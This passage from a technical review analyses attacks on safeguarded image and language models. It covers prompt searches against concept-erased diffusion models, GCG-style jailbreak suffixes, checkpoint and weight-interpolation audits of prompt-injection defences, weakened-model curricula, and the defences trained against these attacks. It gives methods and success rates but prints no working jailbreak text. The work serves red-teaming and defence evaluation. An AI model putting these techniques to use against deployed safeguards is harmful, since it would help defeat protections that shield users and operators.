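The probabilities depend only on the differences between errors. If two captions have errors of 1 and 3, the first has a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 88%, and errors of 11 and 13 would give the same result.

The attacker takes a picture of the erased content as $x$ and looks for a prompt $c'$ that makes $p(c' \mid x)$ as large as possible. That means making the sum of the terms $e^{D(c') - D(c_j)}$ as small as possible. Zhang and colleagues simplify each term with an upper bound:

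$$e^{D(c') - D(c_j)} \le \tfrac{1}{2}e^{2D(c')} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-2D(c_j)}$$

The second part doesn't contain $c'$, so the search can ignore it. The first part shrinks whenever $D(c')$ shrinks, so the program only has to minimise $D(c')$.

The bound isn't necessary, because each term equals $e^{D(c')}$ times $e^{-D(c_j)}$. If the other captions are fixed, the prompt with the smallest $D(c')$ therefore also gives the smallest sum. Zhang and colleagues prove this for two captions in an appendix, and the same factoring works for any number. The approximation comes from using denoising error in place of likelihood. A prompt can also fit a noisy copy of a finished picture without making the model draw such a picture from pure noise. P4D has the same weakness.

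### What the simpler loss leaves out

In the same notation, the two attacks minimise

$$\text{P4D: } \|\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon'(x_t, c', t)\|_2^2 \qquad \text{UnlearnDiffAtk: } \mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\,\|\eta - \epsilon'(x_t, c', t)\|_2^2$$

UnlearnDiffAtk replaces the unrestricted model's prediction $\epsilon$, and the prompt $c$ that produced it, with the true noise $\eta$, which the program already knows. Both attacks still run the safeguarded model and compute gradients through it. Computing gradients usually takes about twice as much computation as running a model once, so each update takes roughly as much computation as four model runs in P4D and three in UnlearnDiffAtk. The measured saving was close to the 25% this implies. On nudity, violence and illegal activity, UnlearnDiffAtk took 26.29 minutes per prompt and P4D took 34.70 on the same graphics processor.

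In an ideal case the two losses would favour the same prompt. Suppose that the unrestricted model predicted the noise as well as anyone could from $x_t$ and $c$. Averaged over many pictures that fit $c$, the errors would then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\|\eta - \epsilon'\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\epsilon - \epsilon'\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\eta - \epsilon\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c'$, so the unrestricted model would contribute only a smoother target, which lets the search use fewer samples. With a single picture, the equation no longer holds, so accidental details of that picture can skew a search that targets the true noise.

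PEZ prompt inversion, which has the same target, did only about half as well as P4D-N against ESD. But it discarded the original prompt, so its 16 tokens had to describe the whole picture. Zhang and colleagues kept the original prompt for both their own attack and P4D, and put three to five new tokens in front of it. These tokens mainly have to counteract the erasure, so a noisier target probably does less harm.

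In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) derived a more general version of P4D's loss by requiring both models to give similar probabilities to the same sequence of denoising steps. This loss is a weighted sum of squared differences over all the steps, and P4D is the special case that samples one of them. Hsu and colleagues point out that the differences are meaningful only if the two models have similar architectures. UnlearnDiffAtk avoids this requirement because its target picture can come from any source.

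### Head-to-head results

Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks on ESD, SLD-MAX and Forget-Me-Not, an erasure method that weakens the model's attention to words for the unwanted concept. The table gives the attack success rates, with P4D first and UnlearnDiffAtk second.

| Content (number of prompts) | ESD | Forget-Me-Not | SLD-MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (142) | 69.71% / 76.05% | 97.89% / 97.89% | 77.46% / 82.39% |
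| Violence (756) | 80.56% / 80.82% | 85.85% / 84.13% | 62.43% / 62.57% |
| Illegal activity (727) | 85.83% / 85.01% | 88.03% / 86.66% | 81.98% / 82.81% |

UnlearnDiffAtk had the higher rate in five comparisons and P4D in three, and they tied in one. The largest gap, on nudity with ESD, was nine prompts out of 142, which could be due to chance. On violence, UnlearnDiffAtk led by two prompts with ESD and one with SLD-MAX.

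The pattern was similar for Van Gogh's style, with 50 prompts and four erasure methods. When an attack counted as a success only if the classifier's top prediction was Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk did better against three methods and P4D did better against the fourth (98% to 94%). When Van Gogh only had to be among the top three predictions, P4D did better against two methods and tied on the others. UnlearnDiffAtk's most consistent advantage was on objects that ESD had erased. It succeeded more often for churches, parachutes, tench (a fish) and garbage trucks, with 87 successes in 200 against P4D's 76.

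The nudity result also depends on how many tokens the attack adds. Zhang and colleagues tried every length from three to nine tokens, and the published comparison uses five, where UnlearnDiffAtk did best. Both attacks reached 71.13% with seven tokens, and they differed by one prompt with three. UnlearnDiffAtk's lead averaged about 3 percentage points across all the lengths, compared with 6 in the published comparison.

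With 40 tries per prompt, matching the attacks' 40 optimisation steps, random tokens defeated ESD's nudity safeguard on 57.75% of prompts. That total includes the 29 prompts (20.42%) whose original wording already defeated it. If the totals for both attacks include the same 29, then random text succeeded on about 47% of the other 113 prompts, P4D on 62% and UnlearnDiffAtk on 70%. Much of either attack's success therefore comes from trying many small changes. Zhang and colleagues also report 14.01% for random seeds, but that figure isn't comparable because it is the average success rate per attempt, not the share of prompts on which at least one attempt worked.

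Later tests disagree about which attack is stronger. Li and colleagues gave both attacks the same settings in their nudity tests of eleven erasure methods. P4D had the higher success rate against ten of them, including ESD, by about 15 percentage points. It also had the higher rate against all eleven in their Van Gogh test, but three pairs of methods have identical scores under both attacks in that table, so it may contain copying errors. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports higher nudity rates for UnlearnDiffAtk against five of eight methods and for P4D against the other three, but some of those rates come from other papers.

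These results don't support a general preference for either loss. A strong attack doesn't need the unrestricted model's predictions, which was Zhang and colleagues' main point. Li and colleagues' results suggest that those predictions can still help considerably in some implementations, so a developer who has both models has good reason to run both attacks.

### Where the unrestricted model remains

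UnlearnDiffAtk removes the unrestricted model from the repeated calculation, but Zhang and colleagues still used it before the search. They ran the original Stable Diffusion on the test prompts to confirm that it produced the relevant content. By default, they also used it to make the target pictures.

The target pictures don't have to come from the unrestricted version of the model under attack. Zhang and colleagues had applied ESD to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and they repeated their attack on it with target pictures from version 2.1. The success rate for nudity was 73.94%, compared with 76.05% with pictures from version 1.4. For churches it stayed at 60%, and for Van Gogh's style it rose slightly. Version 2.1 has a different training history and its developers had filtered its training data, so the source of the pictures need not be closely related to the target or completely unrestricted.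 Pictures from the internet also worked in the two examples they show, one for nudity and one for Van Gogh's style, but they don't report a success rate for these.

The unrestricted model is harder to replace for checking the prompts. Without it, a tester can't compute the conditional failure rate or tell shared failures from target-only ones. An outside tester who has only the safeguarded weights may have to accept this limitation. Developers can meet the requirement easily, since they normally have the model from before they added the safeguard.

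### Ring-A-Bell and the text encoder

Ring-A-Bell, Hsu and colleagues' attack, uses neither model's noise predictions during the search. It works only with a text encoder, $f$. Hsu and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that were alike except that one contained the unwanted concept. They subtracted one encoding from the other and averaged the differences over $N$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{+}) - f(P_i^{-})\right]$$

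$P_i^{+}$ is the prompt with the concept and $P_i^{-}$ the one without it. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each pair, so the vector $v$ mostly represents the concept. They used 50 pairs for nudity and 30 for violence. The program then adds a multiple of $v$ to the encoding of a test prompt $P$ and looks for real tokens $\hat{P}$ whose encoding comes closest to the sum:

$$\min_{\hat{P}} \|f(\hat{P}) - (f(P) + \beta v)\|_2^2$$

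The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the concept enters the prompt. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best candidates, so it needs no gradients.

The attack is not fully independent of the target model. Hsu and colleagues used the text encoder from CLIP, which is also the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and ESD leaves it unchanged. The search therefore uses part of the original model, but not the part that generates images.

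Hsu and colleagues also ran their 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts on the original, unrestricted Stable Diffusion, generating one image per prompt. It produced 50 images flagged for nudity and 151 flagged for violence with the prompts' original wording, and 89 and 241 with Ring-A-Bell's wording. The table gives each safeguarded version's failures and, in brackets, those failures as a share of the unrestricted model's flagged images.

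| Content and safeguard | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 12 (24%) | 34 (38%) |
| Nudity, SLD-MAX | 2 (4%) | 40 (45%) |
| Nudity, negative prompt | 4 (8%) | 33 (37%) |
| Violence, ESD | 106 (70%) | 135 (56%) |
| Violence, SLD-MAX | 40 (26%) | 48 (20%) |
| Violence, negative prompt | 70 (46%) | 200 (83%) |

Ring-A-Bell adds the concept to the prompt, which makes its prompts stronger requests for prohibited content. ESD's violence failures rose from 106 to 135, but the unrestricted model's flagged images rose faster, so ESD's failures fell from 70% to 56% of the unrestricted model's total. The stronger requests could therefore account for all of the extra ESD failures. For nudity, and for violence with the negative prompt, the share rose along with the count, which is better evidence that the new wording got past the safeguard. These shares equal the conditional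 failure rate only if the unrestricted model also produced a flagged image for every prompt on which the safeguarded version failed. Even so, a tester who ran only the safeguarded versions would have seen failures rise in all six rows and might have attributed every increase to evasion.

Changing the search algorithm also made a large difference. With the same objective, replacing the genetic algorithm with PEZ lowered the nudity success rate against ESD from 35.79% to 11.58%, but raised it against the negative prompt from 34.74% to 56.84%. Both changes are larger than any gap between P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk in Zhang and colleagues' nudity tests. Repeated attempts also helped, as the rate against ESD rose to 55.79% when Hsu and colleagues counted a success if any of three configurations worked.

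### Defences trained against these attacks

Li and colleagues developed AEGIS, an erasure method that trains against adversarial prompts, after finding that ESD affected related words unevenly. After ESD erased "nudity", the model's predictions for "nudity" and "naked" differed greatly from the original model's, but its predictions for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" had changed much less, which an attack could exploit.

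AEGIS therefore replaces the fixed word in ESD's training target with an embedding that is adjusted throughout training. The adjustments bring the original, unrestricted model's prediction for this embedding close to the original and current models' predictions for the erased word. Li and colleagues argue that the resulting embedding lies near the centre of the group of related words. Adding this change alone to ESD lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76.05% to 26.06%. To protect other content, AEGIS also pulls the weights back towards their original values whenever an erasure step would move them further away.

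Yin and colleagues' method, S-GRACE, retrains the text encoder instead of the network that predicts noise. To find adversarial embeddings, it uses the same true-noise loss as UnlearnDiffAtk. That loss is unreliable when averaged over few noise samples. In their tests, embeddings found with one sample produced pictures less like the target concept than embeddings found with 100. S-GRACE uses one sample but adds a term that keeps the embedding's meaning close to the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against the finished model on 73.94% of nudity prompts without that term and 12.68% with it. Training takes 4 minutes, compared with 1,170 for AdvUnlearn in the same study.

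The next table gives the nudity results, along with two quality measures, FID and CLIP score, which both use ordinary captions. A lower FID is better, and a higher CLIP score means the pictures match their captions better.

| Study | Model | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Original | 100% | 100% | 83.10% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
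| Li and colleagues | ESD | 87.94% | 73.24% | 69.72% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| Li and colleagues | AEGIS | 12.06% | 8.45% | 3.52% | 17.43 | 0.303 |
| Yin and colleagues | Original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.05 | 0.313 |
| Yin and colleagues | ESD | 75.00% | 80.00% | 26.06% | 14.36 | 0.301 |
| Yin and colleagues | S-GRACE | 14.79% | 12.68% | 5.63% | 15.01 | 0.294 |

Both defences greatly reduce all three success rates and make ordinary pictures only modestly worse. AEGIS scores better than ESD on both quality measures, while S-GRACE scores worse. But the captions cover everyday scenes, so these averages might not show damage to pictures of harmless subjects close to nudity, such as swimwear or medical drawings. When Yin and colleagues removed the part of S-GRACE's training that protects other content, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded, but FID rose to 87 because the model could no longer draw properly.

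The table can't show which defence is stronger, because the studies set up their tests differently. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against AdvUnlearn, for instance, was 64.79% in Li and colleagues' study, 21.13% in Yin and colleagues' and 16.94% in *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025). *EraseFlow*'s own method uses no adversarial prompts. In under three minutes, it trains the model to respond to an unwanted prompt with the denoising steps that a safe prompt would produce. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against this method 33.89% of the time. Combining the method with AdvUnlearn reduced that to 1.42%, but the combination's FID was 22.16, compared with 18.92 for the original model.

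The low rates also don't extend to every model or subject. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, P4D's success rate against AEGIS was 35.92%, about three times the rate on version 1.4. Li and colleagues suggest that the newer model's different text encoder and training data make concepts harder to separate. S-GRACE did much worse on broader categories than on nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it on 37.62% of violence prompts and 73.47% of illegal activity prompts. Yin and colleagues found that the embeddings from S-GRACE's training represented both categories poorly, so the training probably missed much of the content it was supposed to erase.

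An attack that learns continuous embeddings succeeded against S-GRACE on 59.86% of nudity prompts, even though all three text attacks succeeded on less than 15%. The same attack succeeded only 5.63% of the time against STEREO, whose training includes that kind of attack.

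## Language models: carrying an attack from the undefended to the defended version

A search for image prompts can compare noise predictions, which shift a little with almost every change of wording. Language model prompts are also strings of whole tokens, but a firmly trained model refuses nearly every attempt, so a search gets less feedback. Some attempts succeed on a less defended version of the same model, and a tester can adapt those until they work on the defended one. Testers can also use a second version to alter a model's logits directly, but the methods in this section change only the prompt.

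### Why text is hard to search

Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about $10^{102}$ possible 20-token suffixes that an attack could append to a request. GCG, the suffix attack that Wan and colleagues used to compare judges, narrows the choice with gradients. For each position in the suffix, it estimates how much each possible replacement would raise the probability that the model begins its answer with a chosen phrase. It then tries a sample of the most promising replacements and keeps the best one. The estimate assumes that the effect of a change is linear, which is a good approximation for a tiny change to a pixel but less reliable for replacing a token, because that is a much larger change.

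Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, measured how poorly the gradient ranks tokens. For 20 harmful requests, they tried every token in the vocabulary at each of four positions in the suffix, then compared the true ranking of the tokens with the gradient's ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was between 0.503 and 0.517 for four models, compared with about 0.50 for random rankings. The same measure typically exceeds 0.90 in attacks on image classifiers.

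Even such weak guidance can help over a whole attack. In 1,000 iterations against Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 63.5% of 200 requests, compared with 37.5% for a search that picked replacements at random. A GCG iteration takes 85% longer, so 500 of them take about as long as 900 random ones. After 500 iterations, GCG had succeeded on 53.5% of requests, still more than the random search managed in 1,000. On Llama-3, the advantage disappeared when the two searches ran for roughly the same time, with GCG succeeding on 44.5% of requests and the random search on 47.0%.

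Wang and colleagues also proved that finding the best input is NP-hard for models in general, by showing that a small network can encode a hard logic problem. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular language model is hard to attack.

Refusals cause a separate problem for attacks that learn from the target's answers. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model, the investigator, to write prompts for another, the target. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 100, and training makes the investigator more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. If the target refuses every prompt in a batch, all the scores are zero and the investigator cannot learn which prompts came closer to succeeding.

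Suppose one prompt in 10,000 succeeds and each training step uses 64 prompts. Only about 0.6% of steps would contain a success. Against a weakened version that complied with one prompt in five, almost every step would contain both successes and failures. GCG has less of this problem because it uses the probability of the chosen phrase, which provides a graded signal even when the model refuses. But that probability can be close to zero for every suffix the search can reach, and the search often stalls where no single replacement raises it.

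### Following the safeguard's training

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) got past this obstacle in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* by using the intermediate stages of a safeguard's training. They tested StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. Both defences fine-tune a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore any in that material. StruQ trains on examples of the right response, and SecAlign on pairs of a desirable and an undesirable response.

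The undefended version was an ordinary chat model. It still had its usual refusal training, so it was unrestricted only in its tendency to obey injected instructions. In the audit, the injected text gave the model a harmless instruction, to print only the word "Hacked", and an attack succeeded if the answer began with that word. A program can check this exactly, which avoids the judging errors that complicate tests on harmful requests.

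Write $f(s;\theta)$ for the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ begins its answer with the target word $y^*$ when the suffix $s$ follows the prompt $p$:

$$f(s;\theta) = \log P_\theta(y^* \mid p \,\|\, s)$$

GCG looks for a suffix that makes $f$ large. Training the defence produces a series of checkpoints, from the undefended weights $\theta_0$ to the defended weights $\theta_C$. The audit, Checkpoint-GCG, works through them in order:

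1. It runs GCG on the undefended model, starting from 20 exclamation marks, until the model gives the target word.
2. It moves to the next selected checkpoint and runs GCG again, starting from the suffix that has just worked. This is a *warm start*.
3. If the search stalls at a checkpoint, it carries the best suffix so far to the next one.
4. It continues to the final model, and only a success there counts.

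The reason to expect this to work is that each step of training changes the model very little. If $\ell$ is the loss that the defence's training reduces and $\eta$ is the learning rate, one step changes $f$ by roughly

$$f(s;\theta_{i+1}) - f(s;\theta_i) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(s;\theta_i)^\top \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_i)$$

The defence teaches the model not to give the target word, so each step usually makes that word less likely. But a suffix that worked before the step should nearly work after it, and replacing a few tokens may be enough to repair it. The argument also assumes that the best suffix changes gradually as the weights do, which isn't guaranteed because a suffix can change only by whole tokens. Yang and colleagues present the argument as a heuristic.

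The audit used 50 samples for each combination of model and defence. Standard GCG attacked only the final model, first with its usual limit of 500 steps and then with as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used on the same sample.

| Defence and model | Standard GCG, 500 steps | Standard GCG, equal budget | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
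| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The equal-budget column matters most because it shows that Checkpoint-GCG's advantage doesn't come just from searching for longer. On Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, the extra steps raised standard GCG's successes from 3 to 6 out of 50, while Checkpoint-GCG had 44. The 95% intervals are about 6% to 24% for standard GCG with the extra steps and 76% to 94% for Checkpoint-GCG, so chance can't explain the gap.

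The standard attack was stronger here than in the defences' original evaluations. SecAlign's developers had reported success rates of 0% on Llama and 1% on Mistral. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to the original code, which searched for suffixes with one prompt template and tested them with another. They also report their own baseline inconsistently, giving the 500-step rate for StruQ on Llama as 26% in one place and 42% in another, though neither figure would change the conclusion.

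The gain also appears with target phrases other than "Hacked" and with an attack other than GCG. On 20 samples with different injected instructions and target phrases, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% and standard GCG on 15% with an equal budget. The success rate of BEAST, an attack that uses no gradients, rose from 0% to 80% on 20 samples when it followed the checkpoints.

Attackers who inject text rarely know what the user will ask, so the team also looked for a single suffix that would work on many prompts. They optimised one on 10 prompts and tested it on 198 others. Against Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, it succeeded on 75.3% of them, while the standard attack's suffix succeeded on none. The new suffix's success rate fell to 40% on 500 prompts from another dataset.

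### How much the intermediate models matter

The audit can use any subset of the saved checkpoints. Yang and colleagues compared several ways to choose them and got the best results by keeping checkpoints where the training gradient was large and the weights were therefore changing quickly. These results are for Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, on 20 samples. The model counts include both ends of the series.

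| Models attacked in turn | Success rate | Average total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 898 (all) | 100% | 4,228 |
| 102 | 100% | 3,077 |
| 64 | 100% | 2,033 |
| 29 | 90% | 1,475 |
| 19 | 50% | 1,721 |
| 12 | 45% | 1,213 |
| 5 | 20% | 798 |

With only five models, the audit did little better than standard GCG. An undefended version therefore helps little if the search has to reach the defended one in a few large jumps. Most of the benefit comes from the intermediate models between them. A step takes about three seconds on an A100 graphics processor, so the audit with 64 models takes about 1.7 hours per sample, which is short enough for a developer to run before a release.

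Other warm starts helped much less. Starting GCG on the defended model from a suffix that had already beaten the same defence on another sample raised the success rate from 6% to 16%. Two starting points from earlier work, random text and the target word repeated, left it at 6%. Three published improvements to GCG's search procedure gave success rates between 2% and 16%.

To look for an explanation, Yang and colleagues gave the final model the suffixes from successive checkpoints and measured its attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the next one. Suffixes from later checkpoints drew more attention to the injected text and less to the user's instruction. Most of this shift came from checkpoints 10 to 50, which also took most of the search steps. The search didn't use the final model at that stage, so searching on the intermediate models was evidently moving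 the suffix in a useful direction. The measurement doesn't show that attention caused the attack to succeed.

Checkpoint-GCG's suffixes can also help repair the defence. The team trained the defended Llama model further on 30 samples containing these suffixes, then repeated the audit on the other 20. Checkpoint-GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Training on suffixes from standard GCG reduced it only to 85%, and training on the injected instruction without a suffix reduced it only to 95%. The test was small and used the same injected instruction in training and testing, so the repair might not hold for other instructions.

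### When only the two end models are available

An obvious objection to the audit is that outsiders never see a developer's checkpoints, so the failures it finds might be out of their reach. Yang and colleagues answer that a security test should assume a strong opponent, as cryptographers do when they assume that the enemy knows the system. They also tested the objection by dropping the checkpoints and blending the weights of the two end models:

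$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_C, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the undefended model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the defended one. The researchers made 51 such settings for Llama-3-8B with SecAlign and ran the same attack along them. The attack succeeded on 18 of 20 samples (90%, with a 95% interval of 69.9% to 97.2%) and took 1,205 steps on average.

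That is close to what real checkpoints achieved, and with 20 samples the difference between 90% and 100% is only two attacks. Anyone with both sets of weights, including attackers when the models are openly released, can therefore construct a substitute for the training checkpoints. But the team tried interpolation with only one model and one defence, and if a defence changed the weights more drastically, the models in between might not be usable.

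Two further findings suggest the weaknesses are real. Some of the suffixes also work on a separately released model with a related defence. After Yang and colleagues first published their results, two other groups broke these defences with attacks that didn't need checkpoints.

### Weakening a model on purpose

The evidence for checkpoints is weaker when the safeguard is refusal training. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on examples of refusals and attacked the result with five-token suffixes. Standard GCG avoided a refusal on 56% of requests and Checkpoint-GCG on 68%. The average StrongREJECT score, which also reflects how useful the answers are, rose from 0.34 to 0.50. The standard attack had only its usual 500 steps in this experiment, so some of the gain could come from Checkpoint-GCG's longer search. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had also already learned to refuse, so the first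 model in the series may not have been an easy target.

*Functional Homotopy* solves that problem by creating an easier model. It is named after an optimisation technique that turns a hard problem into a series of gradually harder ones and starts each from the previous solution. Wang and colleagues treat the attack's loss as a function $F(p, x)$ of the weights $p$ and the input $x$. Unlike text, weights are continuous, so gradient descent on $p$ can lower $F$ easily.

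They therefore fine-tune the safeguarded model $p_0$ to comply with harmful requests, saving the states $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_t$ along the way. The attack first finds a suffix for the weakest model, $p_t$, then carries it back through stronger ones to the unaltered $p_0$. To save time, it skips some states. It tries one halfway back, continues from there if it succeeds, and chooses a weaker one if it fails.

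The table gives the success rates after 1,000 iterations on 200 harmful requests. Each pair of columns shows results for the same search, first on the safeguarded model alone and then along the series of weakened models.

| Model | Random replacement, alone / series | GCG, alone / series | AutoDAN, alone / series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 37.5% / 99.5% | 69.5% / 99.0% | 61.5% / 68.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 47.0% / 76.5% | 59.0% / 77.5% | 19.5% / 14.5% |

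The study's main results give 63.5% for GCG alone on Llama-2, not 69.5%, but the series scored far higher than either figure. With the series, random replacement and GCG also performed almost equally well, so the choice of intermediate models mattered more than the gradients. AutoDAN gained little on Llama-2 and did worse on Llama-3. It builds its candidates from handwritten jailbreak templates, and an easier model can't help much if those candidates don't include the effective prompts. On Mistral and Vicuna, GCG and random replacement already succeeded on at least 98.5% of requests, which left almost nothing to improve.

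These comparisons are less controlled than the equal-budget test in the checkpoint audit. When an attempt on an intermediate model fails, the program discards the suffix and doesn't count those iterations, so the series may have had more than 1,000 iterations. The team judged the results with the HarmBench classifier, which has the weaknesses described earlier. They also weakened each model using the test requests. That would invalidate a test of the weakened model, but here it affects only the guidance, because a suffix counts only if it works on the original model.

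For each original model, the team also took 50 suffixes that had succeeded on it and tried them on its weakened copies. The suffixes for Vicuna mostly kept working, but many of those for Llama-2 and Llama-3 stopped working on copies further from the original, even though those copies had less safety training left. A suffix can therefore exploit something specific to the safeguarded model and cause a target-only failure rather than a shared one.

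### Borrowing target phrases from uncensored models

Both GCG and the series of weakened models need a target phrase. Attacks on refusal usually target an opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) found that this is a poor target. The team ran GCG with it on four models, labelled 800 answers by hand and counted roughly 90% as failures. Many began with the phrase but were then incomplete, off-topic or joking. Most answers were still failures when the team wrote the phrase into the start of the answer themselves, so that no search was needed to produce it.

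The phrase also fits some models poorly. Llama-3 begins with "Here" more often than "Sure", so the attack must first force an unnatural opening.

AdvPrefix takes candidate openings from uncensored models' answers to the request. It then measures how often the target model continues each opening with a complete and relevant answer, and how likely the target already is to produce that opening. The uncensored models supply only text, so they need not be related to the target.

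The search can aim for several of the selected openings at once. If $Y$ is the set of openings and $\theta$ now stands for the attack prompt, it minimises

$$-\log \sum_{y \in Y} P(y \mid \theta)$$

The sum is inside the logarithm, so a prompt that makes one opening very likely scores well even if the others remain unlikely. Adding the logarithms of each opening's probability would instead require the prompt to make every opening likely.

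Replacing the standard phrase raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 16% to 70%. The rate reached 80% when the search could write the whole prompt instead of only a suffix. The paper's abstract reports the overall gain as 14% to 80%. The tests used 50 requests and the team's own judge, a prompted Llama-3.1-70B model that counts incomplete and insincere answers as failed attacks. Zhu and colleagues add that the answers contained no materially harmful information that wasn't already on the internet.

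It is unclear how much of this gain required the uncensored models. Changing "Sure, here" to "Here" improved GCG's results on Llama-3 without a second model. A fairer test would compare the uncensored models' openings with ones that the target wrote in answer to harmless requests, selected by the same two checks.

### Two numerical precisions of one model

*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two safeguarded copies of a model that have the same weights but calculate in different number formats. Operators often change the format to save memory or time, which slightly changes the rounding errors. The team's tool, PrecisionDiff, looks for suffixes for which one copy refuses and the other complies.

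This brings back the older rule of differential testing, in which disagreement is the sign of a fault. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f^{(2)}(x), y_{\text{harm}}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(f^{(1)}(x), y_{\text{safe}})$$

where $f^{(1)}$ and $f^{(2)}$ are the two copies and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unlikely a copy is to begin with the given text. The first term pulls the second copy towards a compliant opening, and the other pulls the first copy towards a refusal. The team set $\lambda$ to 1, which gives the two equal weight.

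In one comparison, the first copy used bfloat16, a format common in training, and the second used float16, which is common in deployment. With 50 harmful requests and up to 500 iterations, PrecisionDiff found a disagreement for 68% of requests on Llama-2, 96% on Mistral, and 84.0% on average over four models. Between 16-bit and 8-bit integer formats, the average was 99.5%. Two copies in the same format always gave identical answers, so rounding caused the differences.

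With a limit of 200 iterations, PrecisionDiff succeeded on 68% of requests for Llama-2, compared with 8% for standard GCG. On Vicuna the rates were 72% and 50%. A search succeeded only if one copy of the model complied and the other refused, so a suffix that made both comply counted as a failure, even though it would be a more reliable jailbreak. Standard GCG is designed only to make one copy comply, so these rates don't show that PrecisionDiff finds more jailbreaks. Each PrecisionDiff iteration takes nearly twice as long as a GCG iteration, and the team estimates that a successful search on Vicuna takes about 449 seconds, compared with 313 for GCG.

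Wang and colleagues overstate the Llama-2 result when they conclude that a change of precision alone can get more than two thirds of harmful requests past the safeguard. Each request also carried a suffix optimised to balance between refusal and compliance. The judge checked only the first sentence of each response for refusal or agreement, so some responses counted as jailbreaks may have contained nothing harmful.

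Neither copy serves as the unrestricted version. When the team reversed the roles, looking for suffixes on which the bfloat16 copy complied and the float16 copy refused, PrecisionDiff still succeeded on 52% to 72% of requests. A suffix that fails in one format may work in another, so developers have reason to run safety tests in the format that users will get.

### Evidence from searches with and without a second version

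Attackers can also learn against the target alone. Burzyński and colleagues cite GPT-Red (2026), which automates attack testing through self-play, as an example of how developers look for weaknesses before release. Their experiments compare training on the original model alone with two ways of using a weakened version, and use the same kind of investigator in all three cases.

In their Curriculum of Models, they fine-tune the target to stop refusing, then scale the weight change back to zero in stages. The investigator trains against the weakest version first and moves to the next when its average score is high enough. This is the same idea as the blended weights in the checkpoint audit, except that it carries a trained attacker from stage to stage instead of a suffix.

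The other method, the *propensity bound* or PRBO, comes from earlier work by Chowdhury and colleagues. It takes answers from the weakened version and asks how likely the original would have been to give them. Write $p$ for the original model's distribution over answers $y$, $q$ for the weakened version's, and $S$ for the judge's score. For positive scores, a standard inequality gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[S(x,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log S(x,y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

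The investigator wants to raise the left side, but it is hard to estimate when the original almost always refuses. The right side uses only answers from the weakened version, so the investigator can use it to distinguish a prompt that makes such an answer slightly more likely from one that doesn't, even if the original refuses both prompts.

The team trained each investigator on eight prohibited tasks involving dangerous or illegal substances and tested it on 39 others. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded against the original model.

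| Target | Original model alone | Curriculum of Models | PRBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 44.2% | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 54.3% | 62.8% |

On Gemma, a weakened version made a large difference. Two of the three training runs without one essentially never succeeded, so the 7.0% comes almost entirely from the third. On gpt-oss-120b, training on the original alone did slightly better than the curriculum and not much worse than PRBO. The researchers suggest that a mixture of easier and harder tasks can itself serve as a curriculum. If the original fails often enough on the easy tasks, the investigator already has successes to learn from and a weakened version adds little.

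Training on one difficult task at a time gave a different ranking. The curriculum had the highest average in all twelve combinations of task and target, although its success rates ranged from under 1% to 61%. PRBO and training on the original alone each succeeded in one combination. The researchers had chosen tasks on which thousands of attempts against the original had failed but a weakened version readily complied. This is a sensible way to study rare failures, but it selects the conditions in which a weakened version should help most. PRBO's poor results also surprised the researchers. Its investigators often kept refusing to write attack prompts, and removing those refusals in a follow-up test fixed only one run in three.

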